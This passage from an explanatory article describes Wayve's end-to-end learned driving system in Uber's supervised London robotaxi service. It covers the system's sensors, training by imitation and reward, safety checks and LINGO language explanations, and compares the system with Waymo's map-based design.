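# Wayve's learned driving system in Uber's London robotaxis

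## The London service and the terms needed to follow it

Wayve is a British company that makes software for driving cars. Since 3 September 2026, people in London have been able to ride in cars that run this software by ordering an ordinary ride from Uber, the American ride-hailing company. The cars steer, brake and accelerate by themselves in traffic, while a licensed human driver sits at the wheel, watches the road and takes over if something goes wrong. Wayve (2026) described the launch as the first autonomous ride-hailing service in the United Kingdom. London was also the first city anywhere to use Wayve's technology for commercial journeys, according to Radio X's *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences* (2026). It was Uber's second European city with robotaxis, after Zagreb, according to Sandle's *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026).

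The service is small, and much of the interest in it comes from the software. Wayve's system is a single neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. The companies say it needs neither highly detailed maps nor driving rules written by programmers. It is harder to judge whether software of this kind can drive safely in a city like London than the launch publicity suggests, partly because a person still sits in the driver's seat.

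### Who does what

Wayve supplies the driving system, the Wayve AI Driver, which uses data from the car's sensors to control steering and speed. Each London car has six cameras and radar, which detects objects with radio waves, according to newmobility.news' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026). The cars are all-electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es that Wayve has modified.

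Uber supplies the customers and the app they order through. James (2026) reported in *Wayve and Uber receive private hire vehicle licences from Transport for London* that the trips run under Uber's existing licence as a private hire operator. "Private hire" is the British legal term for minicabs. Inside the car, passengers use a screen that Uber designed. Leggett (2026) reported in *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London* that they can use it to start the trip in any of 64 languages and watch the path the software plans to take.

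The person at the wheel is trained for the job and holds a private hire driver's licence from Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. On a normal stretch of road, the driver only watches, ready to take the wheel or brake if there is a problem.

Accounts differ on who owns the cars and who employs the drivers. In February 2026 Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan said Uber would own and operate the fleet, and The Next Web's *Uber opens a London waitlist for Wayve robotaxis* gave the same account in June. But James called the London cars Wayve's in August, and newmobility.news wrote of "Wayve's safety drivers", while a photograph caption in Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) describes "an Uber driver" at the wheel. Perhaps the Mustangs are Wayve's own cars and Uber's ownership starts with a later fleet, though this is a guess. Leggett reports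 that the partners also plan to use the Nissan Leaf, first in Tokyo in late 2026 and later in London. For most purposes, it matters only that Wayve's software drives the cars and Uber is the licensed operator.

### What a rider gets

Uber may match a Wayve car with any customer who requests an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort, three of its standard ride types, but customers can't request a Wayve car specifically. The ride costs nothing extra, and the app shows the fare beforehand. Until the car arrives, the customer can turn it down and switch to a conventional Uber. Customers who accept the car use their phones to unlock the doors when it arrives.

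The cars will go anywhere in London except to or from the airports. Uber (2026) said that over 140,000 Londoners had opted in by the launch, meaning they had changed a setting in the app to raise their chances of being matched with one of the cars.

Those chances are still low. Uber spoke only of a "small number" of vehicles and Sandle of fewer than 20, but CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) put the figure at 15, which is also the most that TfL has approved. Greater London covers about 600 square miles, so with every car out at once there would be one for every 40 square miles. If each car made 20 trips a day, the fleet would need about fifteen months to give one ride to everyone who had signed up by the launch. London has more than 120,000 taxi and private hire drivers, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their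 luck on London's narrow streets* (2026). At its opening size, the service can show the public what such a ride is like, but it can hardly affect how Londoners travel.

### From Cambridge to the launch

Alex Kendall and Amar Shah, two doctoral students in machine learning at the University of Cambridge, founded Wayve in August 2017. Kendall has been chief executive since 2020. The company says it has trained its software on London's roads since 2018, about eight years before the service carried its first members of the public. Wayve has practised longest in London, so the service there does not prove that the software can cope with unfamiliar places.

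Uber invested in Wayve in 2024, and the two agreed to put Wayve's software into cars on Uber's network. On 10 June 2025 they announced trials in London. The same day, the British government brought forward its timetable for commercial self-driving pilots to spring 2026. At that point the companies planned to use "Level 4" vehicles, which drive themselves under set conditions and do not rely on a person to take over. Kendall spoke of launching "a driverless ride-hailing service with Uber, starting in London".

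In February 2026 Wayve raised roughly $1.5 billion from investors, including Uber, and the companies said their first joint service would open in London that year. Uber began taking sign-ups in June and had more than 100,000 within about eight weeks. On 5 August Wayve announced that TfL had licensed some of the Mustangs as private hire vehicles. Uber was already licensed as an operator and the drivers were licensed too, so the companies needed no further licences for private hire trips. They planned to let some of the people who had signed up try the cars later that summer, before the full opening.

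On the same day, Caroline Russell said that TfL's approval covered up to 15 vehicles, on a trial basis, for a year (London Assembly, *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London*, 2026). Russell chairs the Transport Committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the city's mayor.

The service that opened on 3 September was therefore narrower than the one announced in June 2025. The software drives the car, as promised, but each car still has a human driver on board.

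In the first week of September, neither company had set a date for removing that driver, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. To run the cars without one, the operator would need a different approval, called an Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit, under a scheme that opened in May 2026. Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, told Associated Press that the process was "still playing out". Kendall would not estimate when regulators would allow a wider deployment, and The Irish Times reported that analysts thought it might not come until 2027 or 2028. Uber said it would add cars as demand, readiness and regulation allowed. Under the August terms, it would need further permission to go beyond 15 cars, and a one-year trial would end around late summer 2027.

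Other companies planned to follow soon. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was testing in London without passengers in September and hoped to start driverless rides there by the end of 2026, if regulators agreed. The American ride-hailing company Lyft and the Chinese technology company Baidu planned a service for 2027.

### Supervised, driverless and "robotaxi"

The licensed person in a Wayve car is a *safety driver*, who sits at the wheel, watches the software drive and takes control when needed. Each such takeover is called an *intervention*. One happened on 1 September during a demonstration ride for the news agency AFP near Big Ben, when the safety driver briefly took over at an intersection, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

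A *supervised* ride has a safety driver on board, while a *driverless* ride has nobody on board to drive. The software could be the same in both, but what happens when it gets stuck is different. For example, a burst water main might close half the street, with a workman waving cars through by hand. If a supervised car stops and won't continue, the safety driver takes the wheel and the passengers are delayed by perhaps half a minute. The software in a driverless car has to respond correctly to the workman's signals, or the passengers will be stuck in the road until help comes.

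The word "robotaxi" can mislead in London, where these cars are legally minicabs. As a condition of the private hire licence, a qualified driver must be in the driver's seat and remains responsible for the car throughout the journey. Most people will picture an empty driver's seat, which is accurate for Waymo's service in more than a dozen American cities. The Irish Times used "driverless robotaxis" in the headline of its launch report, though every Wayve car had a driver.

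According to the companies, the software drives and the human steps in. Russell's statement in August that Uber and Wayve would begin "without actually operating in fully autonomous mode" could easily be misread to mean that a human drives and the software helps.

Someone who forgets the safety driver will credit the software with every trip that ends well, including any that the driver rescued. The Next Web's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) argues that the driver's presence doesn't show that the software cannot manage alone, because the private hire licence would require a driver however good the software was. That seems right, but the companies could have waited for an APS permit, which would have meant satisfying a regulator that the cars were safe without a driver. At the time of the launch, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of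 that process, so nobody had yet shown an official body that the software was good enough to go without a driver.

### Words for the machinery

*Lidar* is a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A lidar unit on a car takes measurements in many directions, many times a second, and a computer combines them into a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. James lists cameras and radar among the London cars' equipment, but not lidar.

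A *high-definition (HD) map* records the lanes, kerbs, signs and signals of an area to within centimetres. A company has to make one before its cars can use it, usually by sending out survey vehicles. An ordinary satnav map shows that a road bends left, while an HD map also shows exactly where the kerb runs and how far the stop line is from the traffic light. Wayve describes its products as "mapless", meaning that they do not use HD maps. The car still needs a route to the passenger's destination, but an ordinary map is enough for that.

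A *modular stack* is a design that splits driving into separate programs, each with its own task. If a bus is standing at a stop with its right indicator flashing, one program detects the bus in the sensor data and another predicts that it is about to pull out. A planning program then chooses to slow down and let it go, and a control program applies the brakes. Engineers can inspect what each program passed to the next.

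In *end-to-end learned driving*, one network, trained as a whole, turns sensor data into a planned path for the car. If someone with a pushchair is waiting at a zebra crossing, the network uses the camera images to plan a path that slows the car and stops it short of the crossing. It learned to do this from the driving it was trained on, without a programmer writing an instruction about pushchairs.

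The Wayve AI Driver is a system of this kind, and "AV2.0" is the company's name for the general approach. Kendall argued for the approach in Fortune (2026), saying that every drive brings something new, so nobody can tell a car in advance how to behave in every situation. Uber's description of the AI Driver as learning from experience "much like a human" is a loose comparison. Fortune put the training data at millions of hours, and a person who drove an hour a day for sixty years would drive for about 22,000.

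## How Wayve's network turns sensor data into a path

Wayve has not published the design of the network that drives the London cars. Its researchers have described earlier systems in papers, and its managers have discussed the current one in interviews, so the main steps are fairly clear, but many details are not.

*Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (Hawke, Shen and colleagues, 2019) is the most exact account, though also one of the oldest. It explains with equations how a Wayve network controlled the steering and speed of a real car on city streets. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021) describes the broader plan behind AV2.0. The best source on something closer to the present system is Kendall's autumn 2025 interview on the podcast of Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, titled *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Kendall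 was promoting a product, and nobody outside the company has checked most of what he said about how it works.

### One cycle of driving

The software runs ten cycles a second and takes in tens of millions of numbers in each, according to *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, a 2025 article in the British engineering magazine Ingenia. Six two-megapixel cameras could supply that many, since one set of their colour images holds 36 million numbers. A car travelling at 20 miles per hour moves about 90 centimetres in a cycle.

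When a Wayve car comes up behind a delivery van parked at the left kerb while a bus approaches the other way, the cameras supply their latest images and the radar supplies each vehicle's distance and speed.

The network turns all this into an internal summary of the scene, a long list of numbers whose meanings no programmer chose. The nearest equivalent in a modular stack is a list of labelled objects. Hawke and colleagues objected in their 2021 paper that such lists lose information. For example, someone walking with a bicycle fits badly into a scheme with separate labels for pedestrians and cyclists. A learned summary can keep whatever helped the network match good driving during training, but an engineer can't read it directly.

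The 2019 system is an example of what such a summary can contain. Before teaching the network to drive, the researchers trained part of it on public image collections to redraw each picture, estimate how far away everything in it was, and mark which areas were road, vehicle and so on. They then used the intermediate numbers from that part for driving. They also added how the front camera's view had shifted between the last two frames, because a single image can't show whether the bus is moving.

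The network also needs a route, because cameras can show the exits from a crossroads but not which one leads to the passenger's destination. In 2019 the route was given as one of three commands (go straight, turn left or turn right), which limited the tests to simple, grid-like junctions. The researchers already preferred a more detailed form, and *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis on Wayve's approach, describes a route map that shows the car's destination. An unofficial technical compilation titled *Wayve* gives a standard sat-nav as the source of the route. That is likely, since the companies say the system does not use HD maps, but they have not named the map or navigation service that the London cars use.

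The network uses the summary and the route to plan a path. In the example, the path might curve to the right around the van, or stop short of it until the bus has passed. The 2019 network planned only the next second, with one straight line for steering and another for speed. Wayve has not disclosed how far ahead the current system plans.

The last step is to make the car follow the path, for example by steering slightly right if the car is ten centimetres to the left of it. Hawke and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not think a neural network should directly control the steering and brakes, because conventional control methods follow a path very well. Under that plan, a single network turns sensor data into a path, and conventional methods make the car follow it. A host of the Sequoia Capital podcast summed up Wayve's system as sensor inputs and motion output with a giant network between,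 and Kendall agreed, "at a very simple level". That leaves open whether the London cars still have a separate control step, but they do compute a path, since passengers can see it on the screen.

A tenth of a second later the process starts again with new images. By then the car has driven only the first metre or so of the old path, and if the bus driver has slowed down to let it through, the new path can be quite different.

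### What the London cars carry

At the launch, Uber and Wayve mentioned only "surround sensors". They had been more specific in August, when TfL licensed the cars. CleanTechnica's *Wayve & Uber Can Now Deploy Robotaxis in London* quotes their statement that the vehicles TfL inspected had "surround cameras and radar". It is unclear from this wording whether the radar covers every side or only the front.

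Other articles add lidar. eWeek's *Uber’s London Robotaxi Waitlist Signals a Bigger Autonomous Ride-Hailing Push* reported in June 2026 that dozens of Wayve cars were "mapping" London with radar, lidar and cameras. The sentence begins by comparing Wayve with Waymo, so the writer may have assumed that both companies work the same way. Ingenia wrote of seven or eight cameras plus radar and lidar, but it was describing the inputs that an autonomous vehicle has to process rather than a particular car. Wayve does have some cars with lidar. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that partners' cars had it, while the one he had just demonstrated in Silicon Valley used only cameras.

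*Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (Dickmann, 2025) describes a December morning near Stuttgart in one of Wayve's development vehicles, which, like the London robotaxis, was a Ford Mustang Mach-E. It had cameras covering all sides, radar mainly at the front, and no lidar on the roof. Dickmann, an outside engineer who has worked on automotive radar for over twenty years, thought the radar looked sparse. He also noted that there was no heavy rain, snow or low sun that morning, the conditions that matter most for a system that relies mainly on cameras.

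The August statement should carry the most weight because it describes the cars that TfL licensed. The London Mustangs therefore probably have cameras and radar but no lidar. This keeps the hardware cheap. Wayve says its sensors cost $1,000 to $2,000, according to Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future*.

It may also limit what these cars can do. In the autumn 2025 interview, Kendall recommended surround cameras, surround radar and a front-facing lidar for cars that drive without supervision, because together they provide "the necessary redundancy". He said cameras alone could reach human level, but preventing some accidents would take more than vision. If Wayve follows this advice, the first driverless rides in London will probably use different cars, or Mustangs with more sensors.

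Less is known about the computer. Dickmann's test car had a compact rack of processors based on Nvidia chips under the boot floor, part of what Wayve calls its second-generation platform. The London cars may well have the same equipment, since they are the same model and went into service nine months later, but neither company has said so. In *Riding the Wayve of AV 2.0, Driven by Generative AI*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Marks says only that Wayve's technology can be built on Nvidia's Orin chip or its successor, Thor.

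Wayve's third-generation platform is separate from the one in the launch cars. Awan (2025), in *Wayve Gen 3 robot vehicle platform to be built on Nvidia Drive*, reported that Wayve planned to use Nvidia's Thor processor and a new set of sensors so that people could take their eyes off the road while driving. In March, Wayve (2026) described a robotaxi prototype with two Thor processors, but that car was a Nissan Leaf.

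### Learning from recordings

A network can learn from unlabelled video by predicting the next moment of a recording, after which its prediction is compared with what the camera filmed. To predict that the gap between a bus and a parked van is about to close, the network has to learn something about distance, speed and how buses move. Training it to drive can then build on that knowledge.

The unofficial compilation says that Wayve trains this way on unlabelled driving data. Kendall, less directly, described one very large base model trained on footage from many countries and kinds of car, which is compatible with that account. In 2019 the equivalent stage used research images that people had labelled. Wayve has not said what its base model has to predict, how big the model is, or how much of its training comes before any imitation of drivers.

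The recordings come from Wayve's own drivers and from delivery vans run by the supermarkets Asda and Ocado and the parcel company DPD, according to Ingenia. Kendall also mentioned dashcams, car manufacturers and robot operators as sources. A dashcam video may come without a record of the steering or pedals, but it still shows how traffic behaves. Ingenia put the total at tens of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The 2019 network learned to drive from 27 hours of recordings by eight drivers.

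### The imitation objective

Imitation learning uses recordings in which the driver's actions are known. The 2019 paper states the aim as a formula, here in slightly simplified notation:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} L\big(\pi_{\theta}(o_i, c_i),\ a_i\big)$$

Each $i$ is one recorded moment. The sensor data at that moment are $o_i$, the route is $c_i$, and the human driver's next action is $a_i$. The network is $\pi$, and $\theta$ is the set of its adjustable numbers, called weights. $L$ measures the gap between the network's output and the human's action. Training adjusts the weights to make the total gap over all recorded moments as small as possible.

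In 2019 the researchers compared speed and steering over the following second. They squared the differences, so one large error counted more than several small ones, and they could give less weight to moments further ahead. For a network that plans a path, the comparison is between two paths.

In a recording of the parked van scene, this time with no bus coming, the human driver had moved 0.5 metres to the right after one second, 1.0 metres after two and 1.2 metres after three. Early in training, the network's path for the same scene is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 metres to the right at those times, which would pass too close to the van. The gaps between the two paths are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 metres. Their squares are 0.16, 0.36 and 0.09, which add up to 0.61.

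The training program then calculates whether raising each weight in the network slightly would increase or decrease the 0.61, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that decreases it. Suppose that after many steps the path is 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1 metres to the right. The gaps are now 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the total has fallen to 0.06. The same weights are used for every other recording, so the network can't just memorise this one van.

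The formula also shows why the network needs the route as an input. Suppose half the recorded drivers at a T-junction turned left and half turned right, ending up four metres to one side or the other. Without the route, a network that always chose left would be exactly right half the time and eight metres off the other half, for an average squared error of 32. A network that always drove straight ahead would be four metres off every time, for an average squared error of only 16. Driving straight ahead therefore gives the lowest error, even though it would take the car into the wall opposite. With the route, the network can match both groups of drivers.

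A good score doesn't always mean good driving. In the van example, a path 30 centimetres too close to the van gets the same score as one 30 centimetres too far away, although only the closer path might damage a wing mirror. A path that copies a human driver's bad habits can also score well. Kendall said that Wayve can tell from its human driving data where "helpfully assertive" driving becomes "unhelpfully aggressive", which suggests that the company does more than copy the average driver, but he didn't explain how it uses the distinction.

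Most of the recordings Hawke and colleagues had in 2019 showed a car going nearly straight in the middle of its lane, so a network could score well without learning much about turning. They sorted the recordings by steering and speed and gave more weight to the rare kinds.

The other problem is called *causal confusion*. A car's present speed is a very good predictor of its speed a moment later, so when the researchers gave the network the present speed as an input, it learned to copy that number. This worked well on recordings, but when the car was stationary, the network planned a speed of zero and the car could not set off. Information about motion in the camera images encouraged the same copying. The researchers kept that information but added random noise to it about half the time during training, which forced the network to use other evidence as well.

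A network trained to imitate human drivers can score well on recorded drives and still do badly when it drives a car. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that recordings show only the situations human drivers got into, while a network's own small mistakes can lead it into other situations, where the mistakes compound.

### Corrections, rewards and new releases

When a safety driver intervenes, the recording shows a situation the network got into and how a skilled person got out of it. Ordinary recordings may contain few examples of how to recover from a 40-centimetre drift towards a line of parked cars, because good drivers rarely drift that far. The safety driver's correction provides such an example. Corrections are imperfect evidence, since a careful safety driver will sometimes take over when the software was about to do the right thing.

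Ingenia reports that Wayve's first demonstration system learned to drive in a day from camera footage, with a safety driver occasionally correcting it. The thesis *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* says that Wayve's first system learned to follow lanes on quiet country roads by *reinforcement learning*. In this method, a program tries different actions and receives a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. A simple reward for lane following would be the number of metres driven before the safety driver had to take over.

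Rewards could in principle let a network drive better than the people it learned from, since they don't depend on matching what anybody did. The 2021 paper gives the example of a future road where most cars drive themselves and can safely travel closer together. Recordings of human drivers wouldn't show how to do that, so a network would need some other signal to learn from. But a reward for city driving is hard to write. A network rewarded only for progress will score well by pushing in front of a cyclist, and one penalised heavily for every risk will score best by staying parked. In 2021, Hawke and colleagues called the question of how to write such a reward largely unexplored. Wayve has not revealed what rewards, if any, it used to train the version now in London.

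The company calls its routine a "fleet learning loop". As Kendall described it, automatic methods sort the incoming footage into groups and pick out unusual events, and engineers look for situations the current model handles badly. Those situations get more attention in the next round of training. If the cars kept hesitating at temporary traffic lights, for example, the engineers could search the footage from delivery vans for more examples, train a new version on them, try it in simulation, and put it on the road if it passed an internal approval that Kendall called "safety licensing". He didn't say what that approval requires.

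Wayve updates its large base model about every month, then adapts it to each type of car's sensors and computer. Kendall said the base model accounts for more than 99 percent of the cost and effort. About 50 people work on it. He named measurement as one of the biggest unsolved problems, including how to detect quickly when a new version has become worse at something. This is a serious difficulty for a single network because the same weights handle temporary lights and zebra crossings, so training that improves one can worsen the other.

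In the process Kendall described, the software learns between releases, so a car's network keeps the same weights until the next release. Uber's phrase about software that "learns from experience" could give passengers the impression that the car learns as they ride in it.

### Safety checks around the network

Kendall told Sequoia Capital that "we can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away," referring to a neural network's confident but false outputs. He said Wayve needs a design that is still end-to-end and learned from data, but also "functionally safe" and able to support a safety case for the car's behaviour.

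Functional safety covers equipment faults. If a camera freezes, the network may keep receiving a clear, five-second-old image of an empty road. Human driving can't teach it to deal with this, because human eyes don't freeze. A small conventional program that checks whether new images are arriving could catch the fault straight away. The safety case for behaviour is harder to make, and has to cover what the car does when all the equipment works.

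In 2021 Hawke and colleagues proposed two kinds of protection. The first was a set of simple, readable checks around the network, each made to prevent a specific kind of harm. One such check would be an automatic brake that triggers when radar detects an obstacle within stopping distance. The second was for the network to estimate its own uncertainty and, when it had no clear decision, hand control to a simpler system that would bring the car safely to a halt. They presented both as parts of a design and listed recognizing uncertainty as one of the problems researchers still had to solve.

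A more recent Reuters report, Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), says that Wayve's driving engine produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car as it develops and identifies safe paths. Wayve has not made clear whether a separate program or the same network produces this map. The difference matters because if the network's internal summary omits a pedestrian in dark clothes, the path will ignore the pedestrian, and a safety map computed from that summary will mark the path as safe. A separate check that used the radar data directly might catch the mistake.

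Wayve's managers are wary of surrounding the network with many rules. Vijay Badrinarayanan, the company's vice president of AI, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations that are hard to predict. During Dickmann's ride, parked cars had left little more than one lane on a sharp left turn in an old Leonberg street, and a delivery van was coming the other way. The Wayve car slowed early, kept to the right and got through. A rule that always required a metre of clearance might have stopped it there, leaving the car and the van facing each other.

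Kendall went further and said that combining a rule-based system with a learned one often gives "the worst of both worlds". This seems to conflict with the 2021 paper, which he and Badrinarayanan wrote with two others. The two positions are compatible if Wayve objects only to a complete second driving system built from rules and still accepts a few narrow checks. But the company has not said which checks, if any, run in the London cars, and the safety driver is the only protection that outsiders can confirm.

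University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) announced a method, developed with Wayve, for testing the datasets behind self-driving systems. The method might show, for example, that a dataset contains too little driving in fog. It does not monitor the car during a trip.

### LINGO and explanations in words

When a car brakes for no obvious reason, engineers want to know why, but they can't work that out from a long list of numbers. Eiichi Akashi, the technology chief of Nissan, which plans to sell cars with Wayve's software, told Reuters that the system was the "most advanced" but that it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Wayve's most visible response to this problem is LINGO, a family of models that combine driving with language.

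Fortune (2023) reported that the first version, LINGO-1, could answer questions and explain the reasoning behind its driving to customers. Its successor, LINGO-2, produces both a planned path and a commentary, according to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*. Wayve had tried LINGO-2 in a simulator and said it needed to study whether controlling a car through language was safe. Kendall suggested that engineers or regulators might one day ask such a model why it had done something. He also said that learning from language improves the driving itself, because words carry information that images lack.

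Passengers in London probably can't do any of this yet. Kendall said in autumn 2025 that the LINGO demonstrations ran on computers outside the car because the model was hard to run on the hardware then in cars. He expected the Thor chip to be powerful enough.

Such explanations first require the model to describe the scene correctly. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Wayve, tested this with questions about short driving videos. OpenAI's GPT-4V answered 59.6 percent of them truthfully, compared with 96.6 percent for humans. GPT-4V is now very old, so the gap is weak evidence of what current models can do. The test also doesn't measure whether a model correctly explains its own driving, which is harder, because a model can describe a street perfectly and still give the wrong reason for braking.

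This can happen because the words and the path are separate outputs. Training can reward a sentence for resembling what a person would say about the scene, and a path for resembling what a person would drive, without requiring the sentence to name what changed the path. If a car slows near a cyclist, most people would write "I am slowing for the cyclist", and a model may write the same even when the path changed because of the brake lights ahead.

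Knowing the correct cause of a mistake can matter a lot for fixing it. Hawke and colleagues gave the example of a car that fails to stop at a red light. Bad weather may have hidden the light, or the network may have connected the light with the wrong lane. The car does the same thing in both cases, but the engineers would have to fix different faults. Kendall thinks that good tools now exist for studying how these networks reach their outputs, but he calls it "naive" to expect to trace each action of a complex intelligent machine to a single cause.

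A plausible reason for a car's behaviour might be far from the real one, as the 2019 car that could not set off shows. If that car had been waiting at a red light with a language model attached, the model could have given the red light as the reason, which would have been true and convincing. But the network was copying the car's current speed of zero, so the car would have stayed there when the light changed. To discover this, an engineer would have to edit the recording to turn the light green, leave the speed at zero, and see whether the planned path changed.

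## How map-based robotaxis differ

Waymo's robotaxis also depend on neural networks, but each car has a high-definition (HD) map of the streets, which Waymo makes by surveying an area before offering rides there. The cars have lidar as well as cameras and radar, and a separate program can reject the path the main model generates. Wayve's London cars have no HD map and probably no lidar.

Judging by Waymo's own technical posts, its system and Wayve's are much more alike than newspapers suggest when they describe a contest between programmed rules and learning. Ara's *London, battleground of both driverless vehicle models* (2026), for example, reported that Waymo operates mostly under programmed rules, which Waymo's posts contradict.

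### Making the map

To map a new area, Waymo's staff drive sensor-equipped cars along every street while lidar records the shape of the surroundings. Waymo then turns the recording into a map by adding lane lines, traffic signals, speed limits and other features, and tests the map before sending it to the fleet. Waymo (2020) described this process, and the company's website still calls mapping the first step in a new area.

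Some details in the map would be hard for the car to work out while driving. In San Francisco, drivers passing a bus that has stopped near a marked "Safety Zone" must usually keep below 10 miles per hour, so Waymo adds the zones to its map. Waymo also marks which shopfronts with roller shutters and lowered kerbs are real driveways, since a car might come out.

The map can also include a stop sign facing traffic on a side road. If a car on that road is approaching too fast to stop, Waymo's software can react before the car reaches the junction.

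Streets change, so each Waymo car compares what its sensors detect with the stored map. When the two differ, the car can choose another route and send the change to Waymo's operations centre and the rest of the fleet. Staff check some of these changes. Waymo had automated most of the process by 2020, but it gave no figures for how often its cars miss a change or how long a correction takes.

### Finding the car on the map

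GPS can be wrong by several metres between tall buildings, and a map accurate to centimetres is of little use if the car doesn't know where it is on the map. The car therefore finds its position by matching its latest sensor readings to the map. For example, if GPS places the car within a circle ten metres across, and the lidar detects a lamp post four metres to the left and the corner of a building seven metres ahead, only one spot in the circle fits both. A real scan contains many points, so the method can still work when parked cars hide some of them.

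The road surface can also serve as a landmark. *Many different approaches to Robocar Mapping* describes a Google map of the road's texture, including the flaws in its painted lines. Lidar supplies its own light, so the texture looks the same at night. Waymo (2016) put the accuracy of its map matching at 10 centimetres. That figure is old, but Waymo still describes the same basic method on its website.

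### From sensors to a path

The newest Waymo cars have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Waymo (2024). The older Jaguars have 29 cameras. Cameras can read signs and the colour of traffic lights, while radar keeps working in rain and fog.

The sensors can also correct one another. If a camera picks up a stop sign reflected in a shop window, lidar can help the software recognize the reflection, as Waymo (2021) explained. Radar can show that steam rising from the street is not a solid obstacle.

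Waymo's underlying design has changed, although its website lists the steps that follow as perception, prediction and planning, which sounds like a modular stack. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned system, the Waymo Foundation Model, with three main parts.

The part that reacts quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects, much as a modular stack does, and an internal summary like the one in Wayve's network.

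A slower part, trained using Google's Gemini model, handles scenes that need general knowledge. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this part can send a signal prompting the car to turn round or go another way. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that such models are too slow to control a car in real time and have too little sense of space to do it alone.

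The third part, the decoder, uses the output of the first two to predict what other road users will do, generate paths for the car, and produce HD maps. During training, an error in the final path can lead to adjustments all the way back to the part that reads the sensors, as in Wayve's network.

The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce its results. A separate program in the car, the "validation layer", checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This program also uses AI, so it is more than a list of hand-written rules.

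### One blocked street in both designs

A two-way residential street in London might be 7.5 metres wide. Parked cars on the right take up two metres, which leaves 5.5 metres, enough for a car and a van to pass each other slowly. If workmen dug a trench on the left this morning and put barriers 20 metres long and 2.2 metres wide around it, only 3.3 metres of road would remain beside them.

A robotaxi travelling at 20 miles per hour is 60 metres from the barriers when a van appears from the other direction, 40 metres from the far end and travelling at 15 miles per hour. At these speeds the van will enter the narrow stretch after about six seconds and leave it after nine. The robotaxi would get there in just under seven, so one of them has to wait. The trench is on the robotaxi's side of the road, which in Britain normally means the robotaxi should give way.

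Before the car turns into the street, Waymo's map shows the kerbs, speed limit and permitted directions of travel. It shows the trench only if another Waymo car has already been past or somebody has entered the planned works. Wayve's car has a route from an ordinary map, which shows little more than that the street leads towards the destination. Its network has also learned from recordings of other streets how drivers behave around barriers and oncoming vans. Neither car has advance information about this van.

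Waymo's car first has to find its position on the map. The barriers hide part of the left kerb, but the houses and lamp posts still match. The difference between the scan and the map shows that something new is in the road, and lidar can then measure the width of the gap directly.

Wayve's network has to infer the layout of the street and the size of the gap mostly from camera images, though radar helps with the van's speed. It never has to output the gap's width as a number, but its path has to fit through. A car 2.1 metres wide including its mirrors would have 60 centimetres to spare on each side. Misjudging the gap by ten percent, or 33 centimetres, would use up more than half the space on one side.

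Perception can fail in both designs. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into roadworks six times, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) to the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On 18 May, seven more Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles.

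The Phoenix roadworks were planned, so the cars could have had advance notice of them. Waymo said that its software had failed to recognise the roadworks, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Neither cause matches Ara's explanation of such failures, which is that a map-based car can lose its bearings when a street changes. The incidents happened on fast roads, so they are weak evidence of how a Waymo car would handle the trench. But they show that cars with detailed maps, lidar and a validation layer can still handle roadworks badly. There can be no similar list of driverless failures for Wayve yet, because safety drivers would normally step in.

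Waymo's model predicts several things the van might do, such as continuing or stopping to let the robotaxi through, and generates a path for the robotaxi. If the path enters the gap while the van is likely to be there, the validation layer should reject it. On a good path, the robotaxi slows early and stops about ten metres before the barriers, close to the left kerb, so that the van has room to get past.

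Wayve's network should produce much the same path, because good human drivers do this routinely. The Wayve car that Dickmann rode in near Stuttgart did something similar when it met a van in a narrow street, though there were no roadworks.

Waymo's and Wayve's systems would probably make different mistakes. Once the van has gone, the car can only pass the trench by driving partly on the wrong side of the road. If Waymo's validation layer enforced a strict rule against crossing the middle, the car would be stuck at the barriers. The rule needs an exception for obstructions that still stops the car from pulling out in front of the van. As far as outsiders can tell, Wayve's network has no such rule. But it may have learned from recordings of drivers who sped up to reach a gap first, and it might do the same.

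If a driverless Waymo car gets stuck, it can look for another route, and Waymo's staff can assist remotely. In Wayve's London service, the safety driver takes over driving.

The Waymo car can report the trench, so the next Waymo car may avoid the street or approach it slowly. The next Wayve car has no warning of the trench unless its navigation service lists the roadworks. Wayve can use the recording in training, but workmen may have filled the trench by the time it releases a new version.

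### Preparation, upkeep and cost

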